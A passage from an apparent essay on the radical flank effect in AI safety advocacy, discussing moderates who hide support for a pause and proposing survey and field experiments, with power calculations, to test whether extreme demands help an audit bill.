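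Moderates can be insincere too. Some AI safety advocates privately favour a pause but ask politicians only for reporting and transparency rules because those are achievable. This is a kind of preference falsification, and it may leave politicians thinking that hardly anyone wants a pause. Supporters of a pause complain that moderates who reject the idea even in theory are narrowing the Overton window themselves.

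Some people think moderate advocates could admit to wanting stronger measures without doing themselves much harm. An advocate could tell a legislator that a pause would be best, but that she supports an audit bill because Congress is unlikely to pass a pause. Others doubt that the harm would be so small, since opponents could quote only the part about a pause and accuse her of wanting to throw away America's lead. Keeping quiet is also risky, because an old message or blog post might reveal what she really wants.

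### How to test the effect

An experiment could directly test whether radical demands help moderate proposals on AI. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of five versions. Everyone would then read about the same invented moderate group, which supports a bill that would require audits and let the government block dangerous models.

| Version | What people read first |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about another group |
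| 2 | A group that wants the same bill and holds marches |
| 3 | A group that wants a ban on superintelligence and holds marches |
| 4 | A group that wants the same bill and blockades an AI company |
| 5 | A group that wants a ban on superintelligence and blockades an AI company |

Comparing versions 2 and 3 would show the effect of the extreme demand when tactics are peaceful. Version 1 would show how people judge the moderates alone, which the experiments by Simpson and colleagues could not show.

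Researchers should ask people both how strict the bill seems and which policy they prefer, to separate contrast from anchoring. They should also ask what share of Americans they think support the bill, to detect a change in perceived norms. Because it is harder to get people to act than to approve, researchers should also invite them to send a real message to their representative. A second interview a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

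The animal and climate experiments put the effect of a peaceful group with an extreme demand at about 0.09 standard deviations, as a best estimate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, a study would need about 1,940 people in each version, or 9,700 in all. If the true effect were zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 0.06 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, which would usually rule out an effect as large as 0.09.

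A further experiment could test the effect of separation between the two groups by telling some participants that both had signed a joint declaration and others that the moderates had publicly rejected a ban. Detecting a difference of 0.09 between the flank effects in those two conditions would take about twice as many people per version. Participants should also match each demand to its group at the end, to show how many had confused them.

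A field experiment might show what legislators would concede, which a survey can't. Volunteers who sincerely want a pause could write to a randomly chosen half of the 435 voting members of the House of Representatives, and a moderate group could then ask every member's office for a meeting about an audit bill. If 30 per cent of the offices that received no letter agreed to a meeting, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to about 43 per cent among the others, but it could easily miss a smaller rise. Researchers could also record which members later sponsored the bill, since agreeing to a meeting commits an office to very little. Staff in different offices talk to each other, so the letters might influence some offices that never received one, and the experiment would then understate the letters' effect.
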